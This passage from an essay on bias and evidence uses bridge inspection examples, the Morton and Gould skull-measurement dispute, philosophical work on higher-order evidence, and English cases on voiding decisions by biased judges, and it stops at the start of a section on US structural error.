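Before the test, the probability that the bridge was safe differed by about ten percentage points depending on which inspector had signed the certificate. After a passed test, it differs by about a quarter of a point. The load test *swamps* the certificate, meaning that it is so much stronger as evidence that the certificate hardly matters. A failed test is even more decisive, because no safe bridge fails, so one failure overrides any number of certificates.

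Unlike screening off, swamping doesn't make the bias irrelevant. A bridge that passes is still nearly six times as likely to be unsafe if its certificate came from the paid inspector rather than the independent one. A driver crossing once can reasonably ignore that difference. But a council that opened 2,000 bridges on this evidence should expect about six unsafe ones if paid inspectors had certified them all, and about one if independent inspectors had.

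The table also assumes that the load test and the inspectors make unrelated mistakes. But the unsafe bridges that pass the test may all have corrosion deep inside the cables, which inspectors can't see either. An inspector would then certify those bridges about as readily as safe ones, so after a pass her certificate would add almost no evidence, even if she were independent, and the engineer should stay at about 99.5%.

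### What the evidence has to be like

Direct evidence on the merits fully displaces the maker's bias only if the evidence is complete, the maker did not select it, and the examiner can judge it without repeating the maker's errors.

Missing evidence does less harm when it is missing by accident. If a flood destroys half of the inspector's file, the surviving pages are weaker evidence than the whole file, but we can still take them at face value, which we couldn't do if the inspector had removed the missing half herself.

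Suppose anyone can run ten small tests on a bridge, and 95% of safe bridges and 60% of unsafe ones pass each test, independently of the others. If the engineer picks three tests at random and the bridge passes all three, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.60)³, or about 4, and her confidence that the bridge is safe rises from 80% to 94%. Suppose instead that the inspector runs all ten and shows her three passes. Nearly all safe bridges pass at least three of the ten tests, but so do 98.8% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, and her confidence stays at about 80%.

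The three reports are genuine in both cases, so the engineer could confirm their results by repeating the tests but would not learn whether the inspector had left anything out. The full record would justify 99.7% confidence if the other seven results were all passes, but less than 2% if they were three passes and four failures.

If the engineer can't tell whether the inspector ran only three tests or picked the best of ten, and thinks the two equally likely, three passes should raise her confidence to 86%. She can do better by asking for all ten results or by naming three tests before anyone runs them. The same three passes are then worth a factor of 4 again, even if the inspector is just as biased.

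The third condition is partly about skill. Someone who has read every page of a murder file may still judge the case less well than a detective who has read the same pages. People are also rather bad at telling whether they know enough to follow a technical argument. Mathematical proofs are an easy case because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. Climate science is harder because so many observations bear on it that an amateur who tried to weigh them all would probably do worse than one who tried to work out which experts to trust. An expert's bias therefore still matters to that amateur, even though all of the evidence is public.

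A skilled examiner can still repeat the maker's errors. An engineer who borrows the inspector's gauge will confirm the inspector's readings even if the gauge is faulty. She may also have her own biases, or share the inspector's.

### Samuel Morton's skulls

Scholars argued for forty years over whether the skull measurements of Samuel George Morton (1799–1851), a racist Philadelphia physician, could be trusted, and some of them remeasured the skulls. Morton collected nearly 1,000 human skulls, measured the volume inside them as a stand-in for brain size, sorted them into races and published averages for each. He filled the skulls with seed for his 1839 book, but found the results inconsistent and switched to lead shot for the catalogue he published in 1849. The group he called Caucasian had the largest average both times.

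The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1978, and again in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*, that racial prejudice had unconsciously distorted Morton's work. Gould didn't measure any skulls himself. One of his arguments compared Morton's measurements using seed with those using shot. Seed is light and compressible, so a measurer can pack more or less of it into a skull without noticing, which is harder to do with shot. Gould estimated that the average rose by 5.4 cubic inches for African skulls, 2.2 for Native American skulls and 1.8 for Caucasian ones when Morton changed from seed to shot. He suspected that Morton had filled African skulls too lightly with seed, and suggested as a "plausible scenario" that Morton gave a large African skull a few light shakes but pushed the seed hard into a small Caucasian one.

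Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose volumes Morton had published. After they allowed for an average difference of about 4% between their method and his use of shot, only seven of his figures were off by more than 5.5%. His three largest overestimates were for an Egyptian he classed as "Negro", a Seminole and an African. If prejudice had caused the errors, he should have overestimated mostly Caucasian skulls and underestimated the others.

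The remeasurement of Morton's skulls comes close to meeting all three conditions. The skulls still exist, other people could measure them by another method, and Morton had no say in which ones they measured. According to a *Nature* editorial quoted in *Gould on Morton, Redux* (Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta, 2015), the team also avoided learning which population each skull came from. Someone can now use the new measurements to judge whether Morton's shot figures are accurate, without considering his racism.

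Lewis and colleagues also checked Gould's other charges. Gould had written that Morton never calculated averages for separate Native American peoples, and that this hid the large Iroquois average. Morton's 1839 book reports such averages at least 12 times, including the one for the Iroquois. Lewis and colleagues conclude that Gould's analysis is probably a better example of bias than Morton's. But their evidence for Gould's mistake about the Iroquois is Morton's book, and the claim would be mistaken whatever Gould's motives were.

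*Morton, Gould, and Bias* (Weisberg and Paul, 2016) points out a more basic limitation of the remeasurement. Gould had accepted the shot figures and relied on them to show that something was wrong with the seed figures. Confirming the shot figures can't show whether Morton underfilled African skulls with seed years earlier. The journal invited Lewis and colleagues to respond, but they declined, saying that their original paper covered the issues.

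That paper does offer another explanation of the seed results, careless mistakes by Morton and an assistant. In the switch to shot, one Peruvian skull gained 12 cubic inches and another lost 5.5, which looks more like carelessness than prejudice. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether such mistakes could account for Gould's figure for African skulls. That figure rested on about 18 remeasured skulls, so they repeatedly drew 18 at random from the Native American skulls that Morton had measured both ways. The average rise exceeded 5 cubic inches in far fewer than 1% of the draws. Random error makes individual measurements vary more, but it doesn't tend to raise their average. So carelessness and a small sample are unlikely to be the whole explanation, and Kaplan and colleagues say that bias remains possible. Michael Weisberg had gone further in *Remeasuring man* (2014), arguing that Gould's evidence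 of mismeasurement was still unrefuted.

*The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) then reported more direct evidence from an archive. Handwritten notes in Morton's copy of an 1840 catalogue give seed measurements for at least 51 skulls. Until then, scholars could compare seed and shot measurements of the same skull only for Native Americans. With the notes, they could also do so for 42 skulls from other groups.

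| Morton's group | Skulls in the 1839 sample | Skulls with both measurements | Average rise from seed to shot (cubic inches) | Gould's estimate of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | 147 | 111 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Caucasian | 52 | 22 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| African | 29 | 5 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Malay | 18 | 13 | 4.3 | (none) |
| Mongolian | 10 | 2 | 2.0 | (none) |

On these figures, Caucasian skulls gained more than African ones, the reverse of what Gould's theory predicts. None of the five African skulls gained more than 4 cubic inches. Mitchell thinks Gould's figure of 5.4 probably came from comparing different sets of skulls. Morton's 1839 average covered 29 African skulls, some of them borrowed, and Gould could find later shot measurements for only 18.

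This explanation works only if the other 11 skulls were small. If African skulls really gained 2.2 cubic inches, as Native American ones did, then the 18 averaged about 81 by seed. For all 29 to average 78, as Morton reported, the remaining 11 must have averaged about 73. Gould had considered this possibility and thought it far-fetched. But Mitchell doubts that Gould identified all 18 skulls correctly, and any error there would change the calculation.

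The direct comparisons seem better evidence than Gould's reconstruction because they compare each skull with itself. But seed measurements are missing for 24 of the 29 African skulls. Wax stains in Morton's copy show where he attached loose notes, now lost, that may have included some of these measurements. Mitchell finds no support for Gould in the surviving measurements but accepts that he could still be right about the seed. Gould's charge now looks weak, but there isn't enough evidence to refute it.

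### What accurate measurements left open

Even when every skull is measured accurately, a group's average depends on which skulls are included and how they are grouped. For Native Americans in the 1849 catalogue, Morton got 79 cubic inches by averaging three subgroups. Gould got 86 by averaging the peoples with at least four skulls each, counting only skulls that Morton had also measured with seed. Lewis and colleagues call that last restriction arbitrary, and without it Gould's method gives about 83. All three figures come from Morton's shot measurements, yet they differ by up to 7 cubic inches, more than half the 13-cubic-inch gap between his Caucasian and Native American averages.

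Lewis and colleagues treat this as a fault in Gould's analysis. Kaplan and colleagues agree that Gould's averages were no better than Morton's, but they think Morton's were no good either. Many of Morton's groups aren't populations in any biological sense, and because of how he acquired the skulls, Kaplan and colleagues think no way of averaging them could support conclusions about people outside the collection. Lewis and colleagues themselves note that skull volume varies largely with climate, and that Native American peoples, who lived at every latitude, cover the full range of averages. This supports Kaplan and colleagues' view, because it means a "Native American average" depends heavily on which peoples a collector's skulls came from and how much weight he gives to each.

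Morton's interpretation is even harder to test against the measurements. Mitchell compares him with the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann, who measured 248 skulls for a study published in 1836. Tiedemann filled each skull with millet seed and weighed the seed. He never calculated averages by race, but the averages from his data are highest for Caucasians, at 39.6 ounces, and lowest for Africans, at 37.2, much as in Morton's 1839 figures. Tiedemann looked at the ranges, which ran from 27.8 to 57.5 ounces for Caucasians and from 25.0 to 54.3 for Africans. He concluded there was no difference in brain size or intelligence between the races, and he condemned the slave trade. Morton emphasised the averages, and after his death the writers who claimed him as their founder used his work to defend racial hierarchy. Neither man explained why he had chosen one statistic over the other.

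Tiedemann's figures are further evidence that prejudice didn't produce Morton's, since Tiedemann had the opposite convictions. They also make it hard to argue that Morton's conclusions followed from his data. Kaplan and colleagues report that members of a white supremacist website took the remeasurement as support for their views, although it shows only that Morton measured skulls accurately.

Lewis and colleagues sum up their view as "Biased scientists are inevitable, biased results are not." Weisberg and Paul reply that Gould thought so too. Gould praised Morton for publishing his raw data, which let others find what Morton couldn't see himself. But raw data let readers check only what a scientist did with the measurements he chose to make. Checking Morton's ranking of the races takes evidence he never collected. Lewis and colleagues cite modern studies which find that human variation is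 mostly continuous and lies mostly within populations, not between them. These findings would count against his ranking even if he had held no prejudices.

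## Whether a biased person who is right may trust the conclusion

If Morton had worried that prejudice was affecting his measurements, refilling the skulls with seed wouldn't have reassured him much, because he would have been packing the seed himself again. Anyone who judges a question on the merits can have this problem, including the person who made the decision. It is most puzzling for someone who has reasoned correctly but has good evidence of being biased.

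### The pilot and Joanna

*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence, such as a sign of bias or fatigue. In the standard example, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials and maps strongly support one answer, but she has to calculate which. She concludes that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at her altitude get the right answer only half the time.

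*Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic* (Knoks 2021) gives the example of Joanna, who is white. She has very strong evidence that most white people have an implicit bias that makes them see members of another race as ruder than they are. She meets a member of that race several times and judges the person rude. What she saw supports her judgment, and she is one of the few people without this bias, but she doesn't know that she is an exception.

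Aisha's doubt differs from ordinary doubt about a source. Someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it can still say that it was sensible to believe the wall was red, given how it looked. Aisha can't say that about her calculation, because she now doubts whether the dials ever supported her answer.

Joanna's doubt also differs from Aisha's because hypoxia makes a pilot's answers unreliable whichever way they come out, whereas Joanna's suspected bias would only make her more likely to judge someone rude. If she had judged the person polite, the studies would have given her slightly more confidence in that judgment, for the same reason that a refusal from the paid inspector is stronger evidence than one from an independent inspector.

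### Why looking again doesn't remove the doubt

Aisha's natural response is to check her calculation, which would work well if her only worry were an ordinary slip in arithmetic. Suppose she gets such calculations right 80% of the time, her slips are independent, and the two possible answers were equally likely to begin with. Two calculations that agree should then make her 94% confident. But if she is hypoxic and no better than chance, two or even ten matching calculations leave her at 50%. If she is biased, her repeated answers will probably agree even more often, because the bias pushes each of them the same way.

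She might instead argue that her evidence supports "enough fuel", that this is the answer she reached, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. But she would be using the suspect calculation as evidence of its own reliability. Sherlock Holmes could make the same mistake in another of Knoks's examples, where Professor Moriarty has slipped him a drug that distorts the judgment of all but 5% of detectives without their noticing. Holmes has correctly worked out that the maid is the murderer, and he is in fact immune, but he can't use his solution to prove his immunity. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz points out that if this reasoning were allowed, Aisha could repeat it over many flights and credit herself with a perfect record, though no one had ever checked her answers.

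Searching her own mind for signs of bias won't help Joanna much either. Kelly argues in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to tell whether one is biased, so its poor record in experiments isn't just an accident of human psychology. He grants in *In Defense of Bias*, his 2025 reply to the philosopher Daniel Greco, that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research. But even if introspection merely misses most biases, Joanna's failure to find any is only weak evidence that she is unbiased.

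### Whether correct reasoning keeps its force

Philosophers disagree about whether Aisha should lower her confidence at all. On the *right-reasons view*, a person should believe the conclusion her evidence best supports, whatever she has learned about her own reliability. A lack of oxygen to Aisha's brain wouldn't change how much fuel is in the tank or what the dials read. The argument is strongest if the readings logically guarantee that she has enough fuel. Learning another fact can't undo that guarantee, so if a rational person believes whatever her evidence guarantees, Aisha should keep her belief.

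The epistemologist Maria Lasonen-Aarnio adds a difficulty for the view that Aisha should give up her conclusion. Suppose we tell pilots to follow their calculations unless they have reason to think they are impaired. An impaired pilot could also be wrong about whether that exception applies, so she seems to need another rule for doubts about the exception, and so on. We can stop at a rule that no such doubt can override. But if we accept a rule like that, we could have started with one that told Aisha to trust the dials.

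The obvious objection is that this permits dogmatism. It would be reckless for Aisha to set out across the Pacific relying on a calculation that pilots in her condition get wrong half the time. Some defenders reply that she should dismiss the higher-order evidence entirely. Others, including Lasonen-Aarnio, say Aisha should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, shows how odd that combination becomes in practice. A detective believes on good evidence that the butler is innocent, but has misleading testimony that the belief is irrational. He decides to let the butler go, and then advises his colleagues to stop him.

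Suppose the paid inspector who relies on the deck's sag is sincere, but has to calculate from raw readings whether it is within limits. She then learns that when the sag is over the limit, inspectors paid by builders get the calculation wrong half the time, always in the builder's favour and without noticing. With the same mix of bridges as before, inspectors like her will conclude "within limits" for 912 out of 1,000. They will be right about the sag for 824 of the 912, and 95% of those 824 bridges are safe. They will have miscalculated for the other 88, of which only 9% are safe.

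Now suppose she has just concluded "within limits". On the right-reasons view, she should be 95% confident that the bridge is safe if she calculated correctly and 9% confident if she didn't. Inspectors would do very well if they could follow that advice. But all 912 of them think they calculated correctly, so they will all be 95% confident, when only 87% of their bridges are safe.

### Believing as much as your reliability supports

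*Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism* (Bradley, 2025) discusses a simple form of *calibrationism*, the view that a person should be as confident in her judgment as she expects judgments like it to be reliable. On this view, Aisha should be 50% confident that she has enough fuel, and the inspector should be 87% confident that the bridge is safe. The best argument for this is that neither of them can tell, from her own point of view, whether she is one of the people who got it right.

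If a person's judgment is no better than chance, she should return to the confidence she had before she made it, which is 50% only if she started there. Joanna, for instance, should consider how common rudeness is, how often biased observers see it when it is present, and how often they see it when it is absent.

Kelly has two objections, which Bradley illustrates with five friends splitting a dinner bill evenly. One works out in his head that each owes $43, another gets $45, and they know that they are equally good at arithmetic. The correct answer is $43. If both become about 50% confident in their own answers, the friend who got it right has to lower his confidence as much as the friend who got it wrong, which seems unfair. The friend who got it wrong also becomes rational just by lowering his confidence, even though the bill has supported $43 all along. The inspector who miscalculated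 is treated even more leniently, since calibrationism allows her to be 87% confident in a bridge when her readings support only 9%.

Kelly's own answer, which he calls the *total evidence view* in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, is that both kinds of evidence count. What a person should believe depends both on what the original evidence really supports and on what she has learned about how reliably she and others judge it. He agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, nobody should favour one reading because it came from his own thermometer. But in that case the two readings are all the evidence, while the diners also have the bill.

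| View | Inspector who calculated correctly | Inspector who made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | 95% | 9% |
| Total evidence | Between 87% and 95% | Between 9% and 87% |
| Calibrationism | 87% | 87% |

The total evidence view avoids both of Kelly's objections, and it fits the idea that good reasoning should count for something. The main objection is that it's hard to use. To know how far above 87% she may stay, the inspector would have to know that she calculated correctly, and if she knew that, she could be 95% confident. So the view works better as a description of how well each inspector has responded to her evidence than as advice to either of them.

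Calibrationists can try to build correctness into their own rule. Bradley distinguishes two versions of the rule, one starting from the person's judgment and the other from what her evidence really supports. They differ in the way "make your best attempt at multiplying 5 and 6" differs from "correctly multiply 5 and 6". People who make no mistakes will do the same thing under either instruction, but only the first helps someone who can't tell whether she has made one. Starting from the real evidence also prevents the careless diner from becoming rational too easily, but then it isn't clear why anyone who can see what her evidence supports should discount it for unreliability.

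### Christensen's independence requirement

David Christensen, who devised the dinner example, explains that Aisha has to set aside her calculation when judging how likely she is to have done it correctly. Philosophers call this requirement Independence. Ballantyne finds Aksel's father an easy case for a similar reason, except that here the person applies the standard to herself. Joanna may consider how common the bias is among people like her, or how well her first impressions have held up. She may not argue that she must be free of the bias because this person really was rude.

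Without some requirement like this, higher-order evidence could never change anyone's mind, because every confident person could use her conclusion to dismiss it. But under the requirement, Aisha must ignore evidence she can still plainly see. It also isn't obvious how much she must set aside. Joanna doubts only one kind of social judgment, so she can still rely on most of her reasoning. If she also doubted how she reads psychological studies, she would struggle even to work out how likely she is to be biased. Whiting quotes Descartes, who noticed that people make mistakes in the simplest geometry and rejected as false everything he had once taken to be proved.

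Christensen admits that, on his view, more than one ideal applies to Aisha and she can't live up to all of them. If she keeps her belief, she ignores good evidence that she is impaired, and if she drops it, she no longer believes what the dials support. Whiting points out that "irrational" is normally a criticism, and it seems harsh to criticise someone for failing to do the impossible. Knoks tries to keep Christensen's ideals without requiring the impossible. He compares them to moral duties that can give way, like those of Sartre's young Frenchman, torn between fighting for his country and staying with his mother. Both duties are real, but it doesn't follow that, all things considered, he must do both. Similarly, believing what the evidence supports can be a real requirement even if it sometimes gives way to another.

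Independence can also be applied to its own defenders. Able philosophers reject the principle that higher-order evidence should lower our confidence, so the principle implies that its defenders should be less confident in it. Christensen replies that a person can have good reason to doubt the principle and still be required to follow it. This keeps the principle from undermining itself, but it allows that someone can rationally hold beliefs he suspects are irrational, which is what many people found strange about the detective.

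### Keeping several answers

Bradley thinks the rival views answer different questions. Whether Michael Jordan counts as tall depends on whether we are talking about basketball players or people in general, and Bradley argues that whether an "ought" claim is true also depends on the conversation. Bernard has good reason to think his glass contains gin, but it contains petrol. Given what he believes, there is a sense in which he ought to drink it, but in another sense he certainly ought not to.

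On this account, the right-reasons view is true when we ask how someone would reason from the original evidence without mistakes. Calibrationism that starts from the person's judgment is true when she has to decide what to think next, given what she already believes. The version that starts from the real evidence is true when she has the time and ability to go back over everything. An investigator reviewing Aisha's flight from a desk can say that Aisha should have trusted the dials, and an instructor can say that she should have doubted herself, without contradicting each other.

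This explains why each view seems right when one focuses on certain examples. It is less satisfying as a defence of the right-reasons view, because Bradley makes that view true by definition: given only the original evidence, a person ought to believe what that evidence supports. Most people who hold the view thought they were claiming something more controversial. Aisha also has to decide whether to fly on, and only an "ought" she can act on will help her. That favours the version of calibrationism that starts from her judgment, at least while she is in the air.

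### Why Bayesians find this doubt hard to model

Miriam Schoenfield explains in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* why the arithmetic of odds and likelihood ratios doesn't settle the matter. In her version of the pilot case, a cargo pilot bound for Philadelphia gets a message asking whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead. She starts out 50% confident that she does, then reads her dials, reasons correctly and becomes confident. Ground control then mistakenly tells her that she has been hypoxic.

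Schoenfield first considers faulty eyesight, which is easy to model. A person can decide before entering a room how much to trust a wall's looking red, both in general and if her colour vision turns out to be no better than chance:

P(red | looks red) = high

P(red | looks red, faulty colour vision) = 0.5

These figures assume that she was 50% confident before she looked. When she learns about her eyesight, she moves from the first figure to the second. The pilot's figures before take-off look different:

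P(enough fuel | dials) = high

P(enough fuel | dials, hypoxia) = high

Hypoxia affects the pilot and not the fuel, so on the ground she has no reason to lower the second figure. If she follows Bayes' rule in the air, she should ignore ground control. This is screening off again, because an ideal reasoner who has the dial readings doesn't need her own opinion of them. Real pilots are not ideal reasoners, and their opinions of the readings can be wrong.

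The obvious repair, treating the pilot's reasoning as another instrument, contradicts the example's assumption that the dials strongly support one answer. On this account, she starts out 50% confident that the dials support "enough fuel", becomes more confident when she notices herself concluding that they do, and returns to 50% when ground control calls. But if she is evenly divided over whether the dials support "enough" or "not enough", then given the dials alone she should be 50% confident that she has enough, which means the dials alone support neither answer.

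Schoenfield considers dropping that assumption and saying that the dials and the pilot's judgment together support the conclusion. But then it is hard to say what the pilot is judging. If she has followed the argument, she believes the dials alone support neither answer, so she can't sensibly judge that they support "enough fuel".

She suggests avoiding the contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of confidence: the answer a person would give within about five seconds, and the answer they would reach after careful thought. Before take-off, the pilot's quick answer is "no idea", while her considered answer, if she worked it out, would be "probably enough". Under normal conditions, the pilot treats her considered answer as an expert's opinion, and working it out changes her quick answer. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops treating her considered answer that way. The contradiction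 doesn't arise because the pilot was uncertain about what she would think on reflection, not about what is rational.

Schoenfield offers this as a model of what people actually do, and doesn't claim that it explains why a perfectly rational being should doubt itself. That may be enough for real decision-makers. The inspector can treat her own conclusion as she would a certificate from another inspector with the same fee, and the ordinary arithmetic then gives 87%.

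### Whether a biased person can know

The inspector's colleague said that the inspector didn't *know* the bridge was safe, which is different from saying that she should be less confident. Kelly argues in *Bias* that biased people can sometimes know something even when their bias guarantees that they would have believed it had it been false. His main example is our belief that the world is roughly as it seems. If we were victims of a perfect deception, we would still deny it, so we are in a sense biased against the sceptic who suggests that we are. Kelly accepts this but says we still know that the world is roughly as it seems.

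On this view, bias alone does not prevent a person from knowing something. Kelly compares three people who correctly believe that pit bulls are dangerous. The first is biased and has no evidence, the second believes it only because of compelling evidence, and the third also has no evidence but was born with the belief because evolution favoured those who had it. Kelly thinks the first person is right by accident but the third is not. As the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads his proposal, a true belief counts as knowledge if the person formed it in a reliable way, in a suitable environment, and its reliability is no accident, perhaps with some further conditions. Bias would then prevent knowledge when it leaves a person right only by accident.

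The reviewer objects with the case of Truenorth, who has inherited a reliable internal compass without knowing it. His friends blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times out of ten, but nobody tells him. The reviewer thinks Truenorth doesn't know which way is north, because from his own point of view he might as well be guessing. Yet Kelly's proposal seems to count him as knowing.

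If the reviewer is right, non-accidental reliability isn't enough for knowledge, but that doesn't show that bias rules knowledge out. An inspector who never looked at the readings, and would have signed whatever they were, is right by luck on both Kelly's standard and the reviewer's. An inspector who took the fee but correctly worked out that the sag was within limits has a reason for her belief, which Truenorth lacks. She might still fail Kelly's test, since she would have made a mistake on half of the bridges whose sag was over the limit, and it's unclear how reliable the test requires her to be.

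It also matters whether a biased person knows about her bias. In *Biased Knowers, Biased Reasons, and Biased Philosophers* (2024), part of a symposium on Kelly's book, Michael Veber argues that the sceptic's challenge is best put as a charge that we base our ordinary beliefs on reasons we *know* to be biased, and that Kelly hasn't shown that such beliefs can be knowledge. An inspector who knows that her gauge is stuck on "within limits" can't learn from it that a bridge is safe, even if it is. Knowing about a milder bias may weaken her conclusion less, because a reading that leans in the builder's favour still carries some information.

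Veber also complains that Kelly's approach is too unambitious to answer scepticism satisfactorily. In *Bias Defended* (2024), Kelly defends aiming for a modest response. They seem to disagree about whether a reply to scepticism must be acceptable to the sceptic, a standard few people apply when they worry about a biased inspector.

In the 2025 symposium, Berker doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense. This matters for the same example, because Kelly relies on that sense when he concedes that we are biased against the sceptic. If the bias is a real fault, it is surprising that it leaves our knowledge intact, and if it is not a fault, Kelly has conceded little. Kelly defends biased knowing against a dilemma that Berker raises for it in *In Defense of Bias*. Even if Berker is right about scepticism, that would not settle more ordinary examples, such as the inspector who took the fee and assessed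 the bridge correctly.

Joanna, unlike the inspector, isn't biased, and Kelly thinks this can help her. He argues that an unbiased person is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to resist pressure to give up her view when others disagree, and *Bias Defended* maintains this against the philosopher Jonathan Matheson. The Notre Dame reviewer accepts that the unbiased person is more likely to be right but denies that this makes her more rational. That seems correct about Joanna. Being free of the bias made her judgment better, but she doesn't have that fact, so she can't use it to answer the evidence against her.

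If such evidence always destroyed knowledge, people would know very little about one another, since most have some reason to suspect themselves of bias. Pasnau (2020) thinks that bias makes scepticism a greater threat and harder to escape. Carter and Pritchard argue in *Cognitive Bias, Scepticism and Understanding* that even if the psychological findings are right, the sceptical conclusion may be less dramatic than it first appears. Evidence of a serious bias took the inspector from 95% to 87%, so she has good reason to get a second opinion but little reason to think that she has learned nothing about the bridge.

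### What an outsider can do

Christensen points out that Aisha's information about hypoxia gives her a reason to doubt the calculation, but gives no such reason to a controller on the ground who is looking at the same charts and dials. So the controller can rightly be 99% confident that Aisha has enough fuel, while Aisha should be only 50% confident.

The controller needs the readings, though. If Aisha radios only her conclusion, the controller should be no more confident in it than she is. The controller must also not share Aisha's problem. A co-pilot in the same cabin is as likely to be hypoxic as she is, and another inspector on the builder's payroll has the same reason to doubt the calculation as the first. An outsider who meets the conditions for displacing a biased verdict can judge the decision on its merits and ignore the maker's bias. But an outsider who has good evidence of his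 own bias is in the same position as Joanna, even if he has never met the maker.

Aisha can regain her confidence by asking the controller. Suppose the controller works from the dial readings and gets such calculations right 98% of the time. If the controller agrees that there is enough fuel, Aisha's confidence should rise from 50% to 98%, although her own calculation contributes nothing to the increase. But if the controller makes a mistake and says there isn't enough, her confidence should drop to 2%, even though her answer was right.

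She can also use outside checks to find out whether she was impaired. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is hypoxic, and that a hypoxic pilot gets these calculations right half the time while a clear-headed pilot always does. Suppose also that the people checking her make no mistakes. One match with their answer should lower her suspicion from 50% to 33%, and ten matches in a row on separate problems should lower it to about one in a thousand.

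## Why courts void decisions by biased judges even when they are right

An appeal court is in a similar position to the controller who checks Aisha's fuel from the ground. Its judges took no part in the first decision, they have the papers, and they could often work out who should have won. But when the first judge had a stake in the case, they may set the decision aside without asking whether it was right, sometimes even while accepting that the judge was honest.

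### The Lord Chancellor's canal shares

In the 1790s the Grand Junction Canal company bought farmland near Rickmansworth and dug part of its canal there. The land was copyhold, meaning its owner held it from the lord of the local manor. William Dimes bought the manor in 1831. After the farmer who had sold the land died, Dimes claimed it, and in 1838 the Court of King's Bench agreed that the company had never acquired full legal title. Dimes then put a bar across the canal and threw a large quantity of bricks into it.

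The company sued, and the Vice-Chancellor, a judge of the Court of Chancery, found in its favour. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, affirmed the order on appeal. Cottenham owned shares in the company, worth several thousand pounds according to the House of Lords law report, *William Dimes*. Dimes hadn't known about the shares, and Cottenham had forgotten he owned them.

*The Grand Junction Canal Company v Dimes* records that in 1849 another senior judge thought a motion to discharge Cottenham's order should fail. But in 1852 the House of Lords reversed Cottenham's decree. It held that his interest disqualified him and made the decree *voidable*, meaning that it stood until somebody challenged it and a court set it aside. The Lords relied on the rule that no one may be a judge in their own case, which they applied to a judge with an interest in the result as well as to one who is a party.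 In a speech quoted in later opinions that Archivo Chile has republished, Lord Campbell said that "no one can suppose" that the shares had influenced Cottenham in the slightest.

The Vice-Chancellor owned no shares in the canal company, so his order against Dimes still stood after the Lords reversed Cottenham's decree. The Lords then heard Dimes's appeal against that order on the merits, and he lost. According to the case summary in *Dimes v The Proprietors Of The Grand Junction Canal and Others*, they saw a difficulty in the Act under which the company had bought the land, but decided that the Vice-Chancellor had interpreted it correctly. So Cottenham had been right to affirm the order, and the Lords had reversed a correct decision by a judge they believed to be honest.

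### Cases where nobody alleged actual bias

In August 1923 a motorcyclist called McCarthy collided with a motorcycle and sidecar, and the other driver's solicitors wrote to him claiming damages. The police also prosecuted him for dangerous driving. The magistrates' usual clerk, who advised them on the law, was on holiday, so his brother stood in. Both brothers were partners in the firm representing the other driver. When the magistrates withdrew to consider their verdict, the stand-in went with them, taking his notes of the evidence. They convicted McCarthy and fined him £10.

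In *The King v. Sussex Justices* (1924), the King's Bench Division quashed a conviction arising from a collision because the magistrates' clerk, whose firm had an interest in the collision, was in the room when they made their decision. The magistrates swore that they hadn't consulted the clerk, who had carefully avoided mentioning the case. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, believed them but held that the result depended "not upon what actually was done but upon what might appear to be done". Mr Justice Lush also thought it irrelevant whether the clerk had influenced anyone.

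Hewart's judgment is the source of the principle that justice must not only be done but be seen to be done. *Lord Hewart* (Monaghan, 2025) describes how courts in Ireland, Canada and the United States have adopted it. Historians rate Hewart among the worst holders of his office and describe him as a judge who made up his mind early, but his unfairness does not make the principle less sound.

The decision challenged in the Court of Appeal case *Metropolitan Properties Co (FGC) Ltd v Lannon* (1968) looked much less likely to be right. A committee chaired by a solicitor, John Lannon, fixed the rents of three London flats owned by a property group. It set one rent at £515 a year, although the local rent officer had said £650 and the tenant had offered £550. Lannon lived with his father in another block owned by the same group. Six days before the hearing, he had helped his father write to a rent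 officer complaining that the group's proposed rent was excessive.

The landlords accepted that Lannon had acted in good faith. Lord Denning, the senior judge, said this made no difference, because the court should consider the impression the facts would give reasonable people, not what was in Lannon's mind. The court quashed the decision and sent the case to a different committee. Lord Justice Edmund Davies added that the rents might conceivably have been correct.

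Two of the three judges also thought that oddities in the committee's decision strengthened the suspicion of bias. Lord Justice Danckwerts's examples included the low rents, and Lord Justice Edmund Davies's included the lack of reasons. So the merits of the decision affected how they saw the chairman, even though the court didn't decide whether the rents were right. This reasoning can be sound, because a biased committee is more likely than a fair one to set a rent below the tenant's own offer.

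In 1998 the House of Lords applied the rule to one of its own decisions. By three votes to two, it had held that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, had no immunity from arrest. His lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the three, was a director of a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case against Pinochet. The Lords set the decision aside. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999) explained that a judge who is a party to a case, or has a financial interest in the result, is disqualified automatically, without any inquiry into whether anyone would suspect him of bias. Other connections, such as friendship with a party, disqualify a judge only if someone shows that the facts create a suspicion of bias. The Lords held that Hoffmann was automatically disqualified, although he had nothing to gain financially, because he was helping to promote a cause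 that one side was arguing for.

In the same opinion, Browne-Wilkinson said that the House would reopen an appeal if a party had suffered an unfair procedure through no fault of their own, but not merely because it now thought its first decision wrong. The House could therefore set aside a correct decision because of one judge's connections, even though it would let a wrong decision by five disinterested judges stand.

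### Structural error in the United States

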